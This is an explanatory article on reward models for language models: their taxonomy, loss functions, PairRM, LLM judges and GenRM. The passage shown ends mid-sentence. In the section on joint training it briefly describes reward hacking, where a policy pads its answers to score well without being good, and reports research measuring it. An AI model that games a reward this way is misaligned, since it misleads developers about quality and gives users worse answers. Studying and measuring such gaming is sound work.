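# Generative and discriminative reward models, classified by what they output and how they compare

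## The two questions that sort reward models into four families

A reward model evaluates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models use it as a stand-in for human preference. People judge a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns from those judgements to evaluate as many more as training requires. Most reward models for text are language models adapted for this task. The language model that learns from the rewards, or that generates the responses to choose among, is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

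Some tasks need no reward model. A program can check the policy's answer to a maths problem against a known solution, or run unit tests on the policy's code. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers work only where a ground-truth answer is available, and that many of them give a single verdict at the end of a long piece of reasoning. Most requests to a chatbot, such as those for a summary, advice or a poem, have no ground truth, so developers use reward models for them. Reward models are also useful in mathematics when a developer wants to judge the separate steps.

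### From comparisons to a better policy

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides reward modelling into three stages: collecting preferences, modelling them, and using the resulting model.

To collect preferences, a developer takes a set of prompts, samples several answers to each from a language model, and asks people to say which answer is better or to rate each one on a scale. People are slow and expensive, so another language model often does the labelling. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, had GPT-4 rate every answer on a five-point scale and then paired up answers to the same prompt whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points. When they checked a random sample of pairs against human annotators, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 75.4% of the pairs about helpfulness and 78.0% of those about harmlessness.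 So the labels disagree with people about a quarter of the time before any reward model has learned from them. (The authors found similar agreement on helpfulness, 74.8%, for RewardBench, an older benchmark.)

Preference pairs can also come from questions with checkable answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces a reward model of the same name (RRM), trained on about 420,000 pairs. For about 180,000 of them, small language models attempted questions with known answers, a rule-based checker marked each attempt as correct or incorrect, and each pair combined one correct attempt with one incorrect attempt.

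In the second stage, the developer trains the reward model to make its judgements match the labels as closely as possible. In the third, the developer applies the trained model, which has three main uses.

One use of a reward model is to label pairs of answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs in which one answer is marked as preferred. DPO needs no separate reward model during training, but someone or something has to label the pairs beforehand.

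In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one the reward model ranks first. The policy does not change.

Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a reward model. The policy generates answers, the reward model assigns each a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with high rewards more likely. One such algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

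These jobs require different outputs from the judge. DPO requires a choice between two answers, best-of-N requires only a winner, and reinforcement learning requires a number for every answer. A reward model that can only pick winners can still be used for reinforcement learning if its choices are converted into numbers. RRM takes exactly two answers and picks the better one, and *Reward Reasoning Model* reports experiments with it in all three jobs. For best-of-N, 32 candidates competed in a knockout tournament. For reinforcement learning with GRPO, each answer in a group of eight was compared with four randomly chosen opponents, and the Elo system, the rating method from chess, converted the wins and losses into numbers.

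### Two axes, four families

The same paper sorts reward models along two dimensions, "reward formulation" and "scoring scheme". Reward formulation describes what the model outputs. A "numeric only" model outputs only a number for an answer, while a generative model produces feedback in natural language, from which a program can extract the reward. Scoring scheme describes whether the model evaluates each answer independently, which the paper calls absolute, or compares candidate answers and outputs a preference among them.

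The RRM paper cites two works for this pair of axes, numbers 44 and 79 in its reference list, but neither is an obvious source for the two-by-two grid. Number 44 is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), which presented InstructGPT. It is known for a training pipeline that includes a numeric reward model, rather than for a taxonomy. The list includes this paper twice, and the duplicate, number 45, serves as the first example of a numeric model. Number 79, a survey by Zhong and colleagues, does offer a taxonomy, but it sorts reward models first by how they produce the reward (discriminative, generative or implicit) and then by whether they judge a whole answer or its steps. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in April 2025, a month before RRM, is a much closer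 match because it crossed "reward generation paradigms" with "scoring patterns".

An example makes the four combinations easier to tell apart. Take the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" and two answers:

- Answer A: "No. 91 is 7 times 13."
- Answer B: "Yes. 91 is odd, and neither 3 nor 5 divides it, so it is prime."

A is the better answer. B is longer, sounds reasoned, and gives two reasons that are both true; only its conclusion is false. (A program could check this particular question without any reward model. The merit of the example is that the reader can check it too.)

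The table uses invented scores to show what a model of each family might do with this prompt. Among the example systems, Skywork-Reward is a language model with a numeric output layer, which gives a score and no explanation. PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin built in 2023, compares the candidates in a pool two at a time. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues trained, writes a critique before giving each answer a mark from 1 to 10.

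| Family | Input | Output | Example system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, absolute | The prompt and one answer | 1.8 for A; in a separate run, −0.6 for B | Skywork-Reward |
| Numeric, relative | The prompt and both answers | A single number, +2.4, whose sign favours A | PairRM |
| Generative, absolute | The prompt and one or more answers | A critique that notes 7 × 13 = 91, then 9 for A and 2 for B | DeepSeek-GRM |
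| Generative, relative | The prompt and both answers | A written comparison that ends in the verdict "A" | RRM |

### Two senses of "discriminative"

The literature uses "discriminative" in two senses. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses it for methods that compare candidates, as opposed to "absolute" methods, while most other works use it for models that output a number, as opposed to "generative" models. Liu, Xu and colleagues reserve the term for reward models that output only scalar values (single numbers). Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, apply it to models with a linear layer on top of the language model, and Zhong and colleagues apply it to models with a reward head that outputs a number.

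The two senses of *discriminative* give opposite results on the best-known systems. RRM compares two answers in writing, so it is discriminative in its own paper's sense but generative in everyone else's. Skywork-Reward scores one answer with a number, so the surveys call it discriminative, but it belongs with the absolute models in the RRM paper's scheme. A system like PairRM, which compares answers and outputs a number, is discriminative in both senses, while a generative model that scores each answer by itself is discriminative in neither. Describing the output as *numeric* or *generative* and the scoring as *absolute* or *relative* avoids the conflict.

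Keeping the axes apart also matters in practice. In the pairwise test of Zhou and colleagues, a "discriminative" model scores each answer separately and passes if the preferred one gets the higher score, while a "generative" model sees both answers and picks one. The two groups therefore differ on both axes, so if one does better, we cannot tell whether the written output or the side-by-side view is responsible. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their results that generative models show great promise in reward modelling. They may be right, but isolating the effect of writing would require comparing two models with the same scoring scheme.

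Other names are less likely to mislead. "Pointwise" means absolute, and "pairwise" means relative with two answers at a time. "Scalar" means numeric. "LLM-as-a-judge" usually refers to a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a generative reward model, often with no extra training. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) notes that "verifier" and "evaluator" are also used for reward models in general.

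### A model can learn from comparisons and never make one

Whether a reward model is relative depends on how it scores responses, not on whether it learned from pairs. Classifying models by their training data would put most numeric reward models in the wrong row of the table.

The most common of these models are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which answer people preferred. Computing the loss requires both answers, but the model scores each one separately, using only the prompt and that answer, so after training it can score a single answer. The training signal (what the model learned from) is therefore distinct from the scoring scheme (what it judges at one time).

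The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues lists training method and scoring form separately, and the two can differ. For Skywork-Reward, it lists "pairwise ranking" as the training method and "pointwise" as the scoring form. AceMath RM, a numeric reward model for mathematics, also scores solutions one at a time, though it was trained on ranked lists of them. Other models are trained without comparisons, using signals such as a right-or-wrong label on each solution or a human rating that the score should match.

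Generative models show the same split. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM scores several answers to a prompt and receives a reward of +1 if the answer labeled best in the data scores higher than every other, and −1 if not. This reward depends on a comparison, but the model still scores each answer separately.

Developers can also convert labels, at least from ratings to comparisons. Zhou and colleagues turned GPT-4's ratings of single answers into pairs by seeing which rating was higher. Outputs can be converted the same way, by subtracting one absolute score from another. Converting comparisons into absolute scores is harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that pairwise models can hardly rate a single response and usually need extra techniques to deal with more than two (RRM's tournaments would be an example).

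"Absolute" here means that the model gives each answer its own score, but it doesn't imply a fixed scale. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A score of 1.8 for answer A therefore means little without the model's scores for other answers.

### Where two by two is too coarse

Some reward models fall between numeric and generative. The DeepSeek grid has three rows (scalar, semi-scalar and generative) where RRM's has two, and models in each row may be pointwise or pairwise. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and then outputs a number from a separate numeric head. CLoud, the usual example, does this for one answer at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues included the extra row because they wanted to know which models give better rewards when several judgements are sampled and combined. A purely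 numeric model returns the same number every time, so combining samples doesn't help. A generative model writes a new critique each time and may reach a different score. They found that CLoud's critiques varied a lot between samples but its numbers varied little, so in this respect it behaves more like a numeric model than its output suggests.

Researchers divide the families differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues put CLoud among the generative models, in a subclass with scalar outputs. The same subclass includes Generative Verifiers, a system whose reward is the probability of a word such as "Yes" after a written check of the solution. Pan and colleagues split the generative class into "probability-based" models, which take the reward from token probabilities, and "critique-based" models, which express their judgement in text. The most useful test seems to be where the number comes from. A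 model is generative if the number comes from the generated tokens or their probabilities. If the number comes from a separate head, the model is semi-scalar if it writes a critique first and numeric if it does not.

DeepSeek-GRM is also hard to classify on the other axis. It can take any number of answers together, write one critique that covers them all, and score each one. Its developers call it pointwise because every answer gets its own score. The RRM paper's wording is stricter, since it requires an absolute model to evaluate each answer independently. By that wording, DeepSeek-GRM would qualify only when it is given a single answer, because with A and B both in the input, the score for B may well depend on what A shows about 7 times 13. The broader definition, which requires only that each answer get its own score, keeps DeepSeek-GRM in the absolute family, but it allows an absolute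 score to be influenced by the other answers.

Relative models are harder to classify when they compare more than two candidates. A model that looks at five or thirty candidates at once and chooses the best or ranks them all is *listwise*. Liu, Wang and colleagues include this in their pairwise class, which they define as selecting a single best response from all the candidates. The RRM paper's evaluation prompt for GPT-4o, for example, has the model choose the best of a set of responses. "Listwise" is ambiguous in the same way as "pairwise". AceMath RM was trained on lists but never scores one, so Liu, Xu and colleagues use the term for a kind of training data and a loss, and they list only pointwise and pairwise as scoring forms.

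The larger surveys add further dimensions, and several of them leave out the question of single or comparative scoring.

| Work | Classes by output | Is single or comparative scoring a separate axis? | Further dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | Numeric only, generative | Yes | None |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Scalar, semi-scalar, generative | Yes | None |
| Wu | Scalar, semi-scalar, generative | Yes | Source of the feedback, reward format, granularity |
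| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Discriminative, generative | Yes | Granularity |
| Zhong and colleagues | Discriminative, generative, implicit | No | Granularity |
| Pan and colleagues | Discriminative, generative | No | Granularity, meaning of the reward |
| Zhou and colleagues | Discriminative, generative | No | None |

The "implicit" class in Zhong and colleagues' row has no natural place among the four families, because no separate model scores the answers. A policy trained with DPO can itself serve as a reward model, and the more the training raised the probability it assigns to an answer, the higher the reward. Zhong and colleagues make this a third class beside the other two. Liu, Xu and colleagues count it as a subtype of discriminative, because the output is a number. Wu files it under methods that have no reward model, and Pan and colleagues file it under the meaning of the reward.

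*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, covers more than language models. Its top-level categories are based on where the reward comes from, what mechanism produces it and how the model learns it, rather than on either of RRM's axes.

Granularity is the dimension that comes up most often. An outcome reward model judges a complete answer, and a process reward model judges each step of the reasoning. Given answer B, an outcome model would return one low score for the whole. A process model could mark "91 is odd" as correct, "neither 3 nor 5 divides it" as correct, and "so it is prime" as wrong, which gives the policy feedback on where the reasoning failed. Pan and colleagues' last dimension, the meaning of the reward, matters at the level of steps because a step can be true and still lead nowhere. A developer has to decide whether the reward for "neither 3 nor 5 divides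 it" should reflect that the step is correct or that the reasoning is heading for a wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is devoted to process models. Granularity is separate from the output axis. Liu, Xu and colleagues list both numeric process models, such as OmegaPRM, and generative ones, such as ThinkPRM, which writes out a chain of verification before it judges the steps.

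## How numeric reward models turn text into a score

A numeric reward model starts as an ordinary language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, or list of numbers, for every token. The vector at the final layer is the token's *hidden state*. When the model generates text, an output layer converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

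To build a reward model, developers remove that output layer and attach a much smaller one, the *scalar head*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe the usual recipe. They join the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into one text, run it through the language model, and take a final-layer hidden state $h(x, y)$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The head is a linear layer, which here just means a list of $d$ weights $w$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the reward:

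$$r(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y)$$

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses the hidden state at the token that ends the response. In most current language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at the end can reflect the whole prompt and the whole answer. In answer A to the question about 91 ("No. 91 is 7 times 13"), the vector at "No" cannot contain anything about the factorisation that follows.

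The head starts with random weights, so its first scores are arbitrary. Training usually adjusts both the head and the language model underneath, and much of the learning seems to happen in the language model. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a small reward model trained on 400,000 pairs scored 72.1 on test pairs from the same collection, while a "frozen" version, in which presumably only the head learned, scored 63.8.

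The architecture has changed little. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes a pretrained language model with a linear projection that maps its final hidden state to one number.

### Learning from pairs: the Bradley-Terry loss

The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind. Its name comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which every item has a strength and the difference between two strengths predicts which item wins. Here the strengths are the rewards:

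$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the formula assigns to the answer people preferred.

Suppose that partway through training the model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B, which claims that 91 is prime, a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. If the annotator preferred A, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the annotator preferred B, which has a predicted probability of about 0.18, the loss is about 1.70. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be about 0.69 for either label.

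Training then raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the other. The size of the adjustment is one minus the probability the model gave to the preferred answer, so it is 0.18 when the label favours A and 0.82 when it favours B. The model therefore changes most on pairs it confidently ranks the wrong way round. The adjustment never quite reaches zero, and the scores have no fixed range. The best model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave rewards between −33.5 and about 2.7 on one benchmark.

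The predicted probability is also useful after training. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the model's confidence in a preference. The paper points out that a model can rank the right answer first with dangerously low confidence, which a count of correct pairs would not show.

The basic loss ignores how much better the preferred answer is. Annotators often record this, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested two ways to use it, with $m$ equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss, which they took from earlier work, subtracts $m$ from the score difference before applying the sigmoid. Their own scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the losses are:

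| Annotators' label | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| A is better | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| A is much better | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.60 |

The margin loss treats a gap of 1.5 as badly wrong when the label is "much better", because it asks for a gap of at least about 3. The scaled loss asks for no particular gap. It has the same effect as showing the model the clear-cut pairs more often. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss reached 92.7. (The overall score averages the accuracy in four categories, and guessing would give about 50.)

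### Learning from ratings: regression

A developer who has ratings of single responses can skip the comparison and train the head to predict the rating. The loss is the squared error. If annotators gave answer A a 4 for helpfulness and the model outputs 3.2, the loss is 0.8 squared, or 0.64.

The head can also predict several ratings at once, using a separate list of weights for each attribute and applying them all to the same hidden state. HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, has human ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a model trained to predict all of them outputs five numbers.

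A regression model's score can be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that their regression models' scores typically stay within the range of the training ratings, where 0 means an unhelpful response and 4 a perfectly helpful one. A developer can therefore discard every response that scores below, say, 3 without comparing it to other responses.

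Ratings are coarse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating. Rating several attributes also creates a problem, because reinforcement learning needs one reward and the attributes can conflict. The simple solution is a fixed weighted sum. ArmoRM, a model described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), learns the weights instead. Its developers first trained it to predict the ratings, then used the Bradley-Terry loss to train only a small "gating" layer that combines the predicted ratings into one score.

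Ratings are also harder to collect than choices between two answers. Zhang and colleagues say that good human ratings are scarce (HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 rated responses) and that larger sets rely on language models as annotators. As evidence that human ratings are more valuable, they cite a 2-billion-parameter model that did better after training on HelpSteer2 than on UltraFeedback, which has 240,000 responses rated by GPT models. But in their own results, a larger model, Mistral 7B, scored higher on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback (76.3) than on HelpSteer2 (66.0).

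### A comparison on matched data

It was hard to tell which loss was better when each was used with a different dataset, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected preferences for prompts and responses that already had HelpSteer2 ratings. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and they had to choose the better response unless both were too bad to compare. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements, then dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, which left 7,118 pairs. They didn't derive the preferences from the ratings because models trained on such labels had done poorly in early experiments.

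All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, the scaled Bradley-Terry loss scored 92.7, and regression on all five attributes scored 92.4. The 0.3-point gap between the top two is too small to show which is better. The paper concludes that the choice of loss matters less than whether it uses all the information in the labels, which is consistent with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scoring lower.

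Combining the methods in sequence worked better. Training the helpfulness regression model further with the scaled loss gave 93.7. ExPO then raised the score to 94.1 by moving the weights further in the direction they had moved during this second stage. The order alone doesn't explain the gain, since continuing with the ordinary loss gave 92.7 and the margin loss 93.0, neither better than the regression model. The combined model also learned from two sets of labels, while each single-loss model learned from one.

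### Training both losses at once

Zhang and colleagues combine the losses simultaneously. (Zhang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.) Their model, SMORM, has one language model with two linear heads. The preference head outputs a single score, and the attribute head outputs one score per attribute. The training loss adds the two objectives:

$$-\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})\big) \; + \; \lVert W_M^\top h - \text{ratings} \rVert^2$$

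The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. At run time, one pass through the language model feeds both heads. The developer can then use the preference score, the mean of the attribute scores, or an average of the two.

The paper claims that each head compensates for a weakness in the other. Rating data teaches the shared language model to represent several aspects of quality, which should make the preference head less vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to produce answers that score well without being good, for instance by padding them. Preference pairs are plentiful, and training on them should help the attribute head rank responses properly despite having few ratings.

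They support this with two theorems. One states that a response's average attribute score $r_m$ cannot fall below a floor set by its preference score $r_s$:

$$r_m \ge c \, r_s - \varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that the attribute ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the preference score. A higher preference score then means a higher floor on the attribute score, but the attribute score itself may still be lower. The floor is also of little use if $\varepsilon$ is large, and $\varepsilon$ grows with the size of the hidden states. The other theorem relies on two kinds of labels carrying more information about shared parameters than one kind does, so the estimates should vary less. It holds in the limit of large datasets and assumes the same positive correlation.

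The RewardBench results are more persuasive. Each cell shows a head trained alone and then the same head trained jointly.

| Starting model and data | Preference head | Attribute head |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 |
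| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 |

Every score rises, but the joint model also had more data than either head alone. A smaller experiment partly controls for this by deriving the pairs from the ratings, so joint training added no new annotations. The attribute head still gained 5.5 points with HelpSteer2 and 6.3 with UltraFeedback. Both models started near chance, at 51.3 and 50.0, so it's unclear how much of these gains would carry over to a strong reward model.

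The 7B model scores 89.0 and the 70B model 88.8, which is closer to a tie than to the clear win the paper emphasizes. The result is still notable because both models learned from the same 20,000 ratings, although the smaller one also had 40,000 preference pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report a higher score, 92.0, for a 340B model trained on those ratings.

To test for reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the resulting answers to 500 prompts. Policies trained with the joint model's preference head won 71% to 76% of comparisons against policies trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. During training, scores for all five attributes improved with the joint model. With the ordinary model, complexity and verbosity improved, but helpfulness, correctness and coherence declined. The attribute scores came from the joint model's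 own attribute head, so this evidence for the claimed mechanism is partly circular.

### PairRM: one number for two answers

All of these models, even those trained on pairs, score one response at a time. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) argues that this is a weakness when the candidates come from capable language models, because the answers may differ by only a few important words and even people find it hard to judge quality without a direct comparison. The paper's alternative, PairRanker (available as PairRM), reads both answers together.

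The input is a single sequence containing the prompt, the first candidate and the second candidate, each preceded by a special marker token. The language model, DeBERTa, has about 400 million parameters and lets every token draw on every other token in the sequence. It can therefore use "7 times 13" from answer A while processing "so it is prime" in answer B. A small neural network then scores each candidate from the final vectors at the prompt's marker and that candidate's marker. The verdict is the difference between the two scores. Scores of 1.5 for A and −0.9 for B would give +2.4 in favour of A.

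The training labels in the paper came from an automatic text-similarity metric, not from people. Each prompt had a reference answer, and the candidate closer to it was labelled the better one. Five pairs per prompt were enough for decent results. Swapping the two candidates can change the verdict, so the developers shuffled their order during training. Only the winner's score contributes to the published loss. If the formula is taken literally, a model could minimise the loss by giving every candidate a very high score, and it is unclear what would push the loser's score down.

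To choose among many candidates, PairRM has to combine its verdicts. The paper's default method, MaxLogits, compares every pair in both orders. It adds up the verdicts from the comparisons in which a candidate came first and subtracts those in which it came second. MaxWins counts victories instead. Suppose there is a third answer, C, which says only "No, it isn't prime." With invented verdicts, where a positive number favours the candidate in the row:

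| Shown first | Against A | Against B | Against C | MaxLogits | MaxWins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +2.4 | +0.9 | 6.4 | 4 |
| B | −2.0 | – | −1.2 | −7.2 | 0 |
| C | −1.1 | +1.6 | – | 0.8 | 2 |

A's total is the sum of its row (2.4 + 0.9) minus the sum of its column (−2.0 − 1.1), or 6.4. The MaxLogits totals always add up to zero. Each total measures a candidate relative to the others in this pool, so it would change if one of them were removed.

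The full table requires $N(N-1)$ passes through the model for $N$ candidates. With the 11 candidates per prompt in the paper's experiments, that is 110 passes, compared with 11 for an absolute model. Jiang and colleagues also offer a shortcut that compares the current best candidate with each remaining one in turn, so ten comparisons are enough. They found that it performed very well for the compute it used, although MaxLogits gave the best results. The passes under MaxLogits are independent, so they can run in parallel.

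In those experiments, 11 language models wrote the candidates, and ChatGPT ranked them for reference. The answers PairRanker chose had an average rank of 3.20, where 1 is best. The average was 3.50 and 3.66 for the two trained rankers that score candidates one at a time, and 3.90 for always using the best single language model. But ChatGPT ranked the candidates by comparing them in pairs, which may favour a ranker that works the same way.

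PairRM cannot rate a single response because it takes two candidates as input, and each candidate's score depends on the other. Its Hugging Face model card describes the outputs as measures of *relative* quality. A developer could use a fixed reference answer as the second candidate, but the score would depend on that reference, so a mediocre answer would score well against a bad one.

Newer models use the same scheme in narrower fields. PEAR, a 2026 model on Hugging Face, takes a source sentence and two translations and returns a positive number if the first is better and a negative one if the second is. Its software can also score the pair in both orders.

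### Consequences of a purely numeric output

A numeric model needs one forward pass per judgement, so the text goes through the layers once and the model generates no new text. According to Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, this takes as much compute as generating one token, compared with hundreds for a model that writes out its comparison. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can use an absolute model's scores without converting them.

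A numeric reward model gives the same text the same score on every run, so developers who want several different scores have to train several models. Zhang and colleagues report results for ensembles of three Bradley-Terry models trained from different random starting points. The ensembles beat a single model in all four settings of the earlier table, but only by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

A single number also doesn't show why an answer got its score. If answer B outscores answer A, the developer can't tell whether the model missed that 7 × 13 is 91 or rewarded the longer answer. An attribute head helps a little, since a low correctness score with a high verbosity score is a clue, but it can't identify the mistake. The model can't write out 7 × 13 and check the product before it gives a score, so any such check has to happen inside its layers during the one pass.

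To get this simplicity, developers discard the part of the language model that produced text. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the result a "capability gap", because pretraining and instruction tuning taught the model to follow written directions and reason step by step, but a numeric reward model makes little use of either skill. GRM (unrelated to DeepSeek-GRM) is an attempt to preserve more of the original model by adding a text-generation objective to reward training. Evidence on whether this helps is inconsistent. In the GRM developers' own figures, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, most variants score higher than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But when Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the text objective themselves, GRM's RewardBench score ranged from about 45 to 65 and stayed below the ordinary model's throughout. They suspect that predicting text and predicting rewards require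 conflicting changes to the shared layers.

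## How generative reward models turn a written judgement into a reward

A generative reward model writes a judgement, and a program then takes the reward either from the text or from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. The model keeps the pretrained language model's output layer, which a numeric reward model lacks, so a capable language model can act as a judge without being trained for the job.

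### Prompted judges and stated scores

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and described three kinds of prompt. A pairwise prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge picks a winner or declares a tie. With a single-answer prompt, the judge scores one answer. A reference-guided prompt also includes a correct solution. GPT-4's judgements matched people's in over 80% of the comparisons tested, about as often as people agreed with each other.

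The formats have hardly changed since, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same three. Its single-answer template has a field for reasoning and then one for an integer from 1 to 10. A program reads the integer from the second field, which might be 9 for answer A to the question about 91. With a pairwise prompt, the program looks for the verdict instead.

The order of the fields matters because each token depends only on the tokens before it, so a calculation can change the score only if the judge writes it down first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested judges on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 6, and a reference solution reduced it to 3. The test is tiny and the model is old.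 When GPT-4 saw only the question, it could solve one of the problems it had misjudged, so the answers in the prompt had misled it.

Stated scores are also coarse and unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts. Each model rated every answer ten times, with some randomness in token choice. The most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some gave it only 40% to 50% of the time.

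Ties were common because most ratings fell near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave both answers the same rating in 42.5% of pairs and rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27.1%. A tied pair provides no preference label for DPO, and when answers tie for first in a best-of-N ranking, the choice between them is random.

### The probability of the verdict token

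A program can also ignore the token that the judge outputs and read the probabilities of all the possible tokens instead. For a score from 1 to 10, Girrbach and colleagues multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results:

$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{10} n \cdot p(n \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose the judge's most likely score is 9 for both answer A and answer C ("No, it isn't prime"). For A, it gives 8 a probability of 0.3, 9 a probability of 0.5 and 10 a probability of 0.2. For C, it gives 8 a probability of 0.4 and 9 a probability of 0.6. The stated scores would probably tie, but the weighted scores are 8.9 for A and 8.6 for C. The weighted scores are also the same on every run, because nothing is sampled.

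Another option is to ask the model whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes". In the experiments by Girrbach and colleagues, both methods generally matched or beat stated ten-point scores at picking the preferred answer, with gains of up to 5 points in average accuracy. The exception was Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, which didn't follow the new prompts. Most of the "yes" probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they matched people's graded ratings poorly. That may be acceptable when an answer is either right or wrong, as with a question about prime numbers, but it's a drawback for judging a poem.

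Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model, GenRM, to produce this kind of probability. They used ordinary next-token prediction, the objective from pretraining. If $v$ is the judgement the model should write about response $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t})$$

where $v_t$ is one token of the judgement and $v_{<t}$ is everything before it. In the simplest version, the judgement is a single token, "Yes" or "No", in reply to the question "Is the answer correct?" Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for answer A. The target is "Yes", so the loss is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11. If it gives "No" a probability of only 0.3 for answer B, the loss is about 1.20, and training raises the probability of "No". Afterwards, the reward for any answer is the probability of "Yes".

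This version of GenRM falls between numeric and generative reward models. It needs one forward pass, writes no explanation and always returns the same number for the same text. The numeric classifier that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used for comparison works almost the same way, since it takes its score from a special token in the vocabulary. GenRM has an advantage because "Yes" and "No" already have meanings from pretraining. The shared loss also lets developers add correct solutions to the training data, so the model learns to solve problems while it learns to check them.

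Wu describes GenRM's output as a scalar reward from a generative model. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who developed DeepSeek-GRM, class token probabilities as semi-scalar, with the probability replacing the numeric head. Under the test adopted earlier, GenRM is generative because its number comes from the probability of a token.

A second version, GenRM-CoT, is easier to classify because it writes a step-by-step check (a "chain of thought") before the verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution leaves out the word "each" and calculates a price of $8 for the pair instead of $16. The numeric classifier scored this solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT recalculated the price, found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

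To train such a model, developers need written checks as well as verdicts. For grade-school maths, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the checks. They showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, because keeping only the checks with the right verdict wasn't enough. A guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so a flawed check could still be kept. They left the reference solution out of the training input for GenRM, their reward model, because GenRM wouldn't have one in use.

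A new check may reach a different conclusion, so the model can write $K$ checks and average the results:

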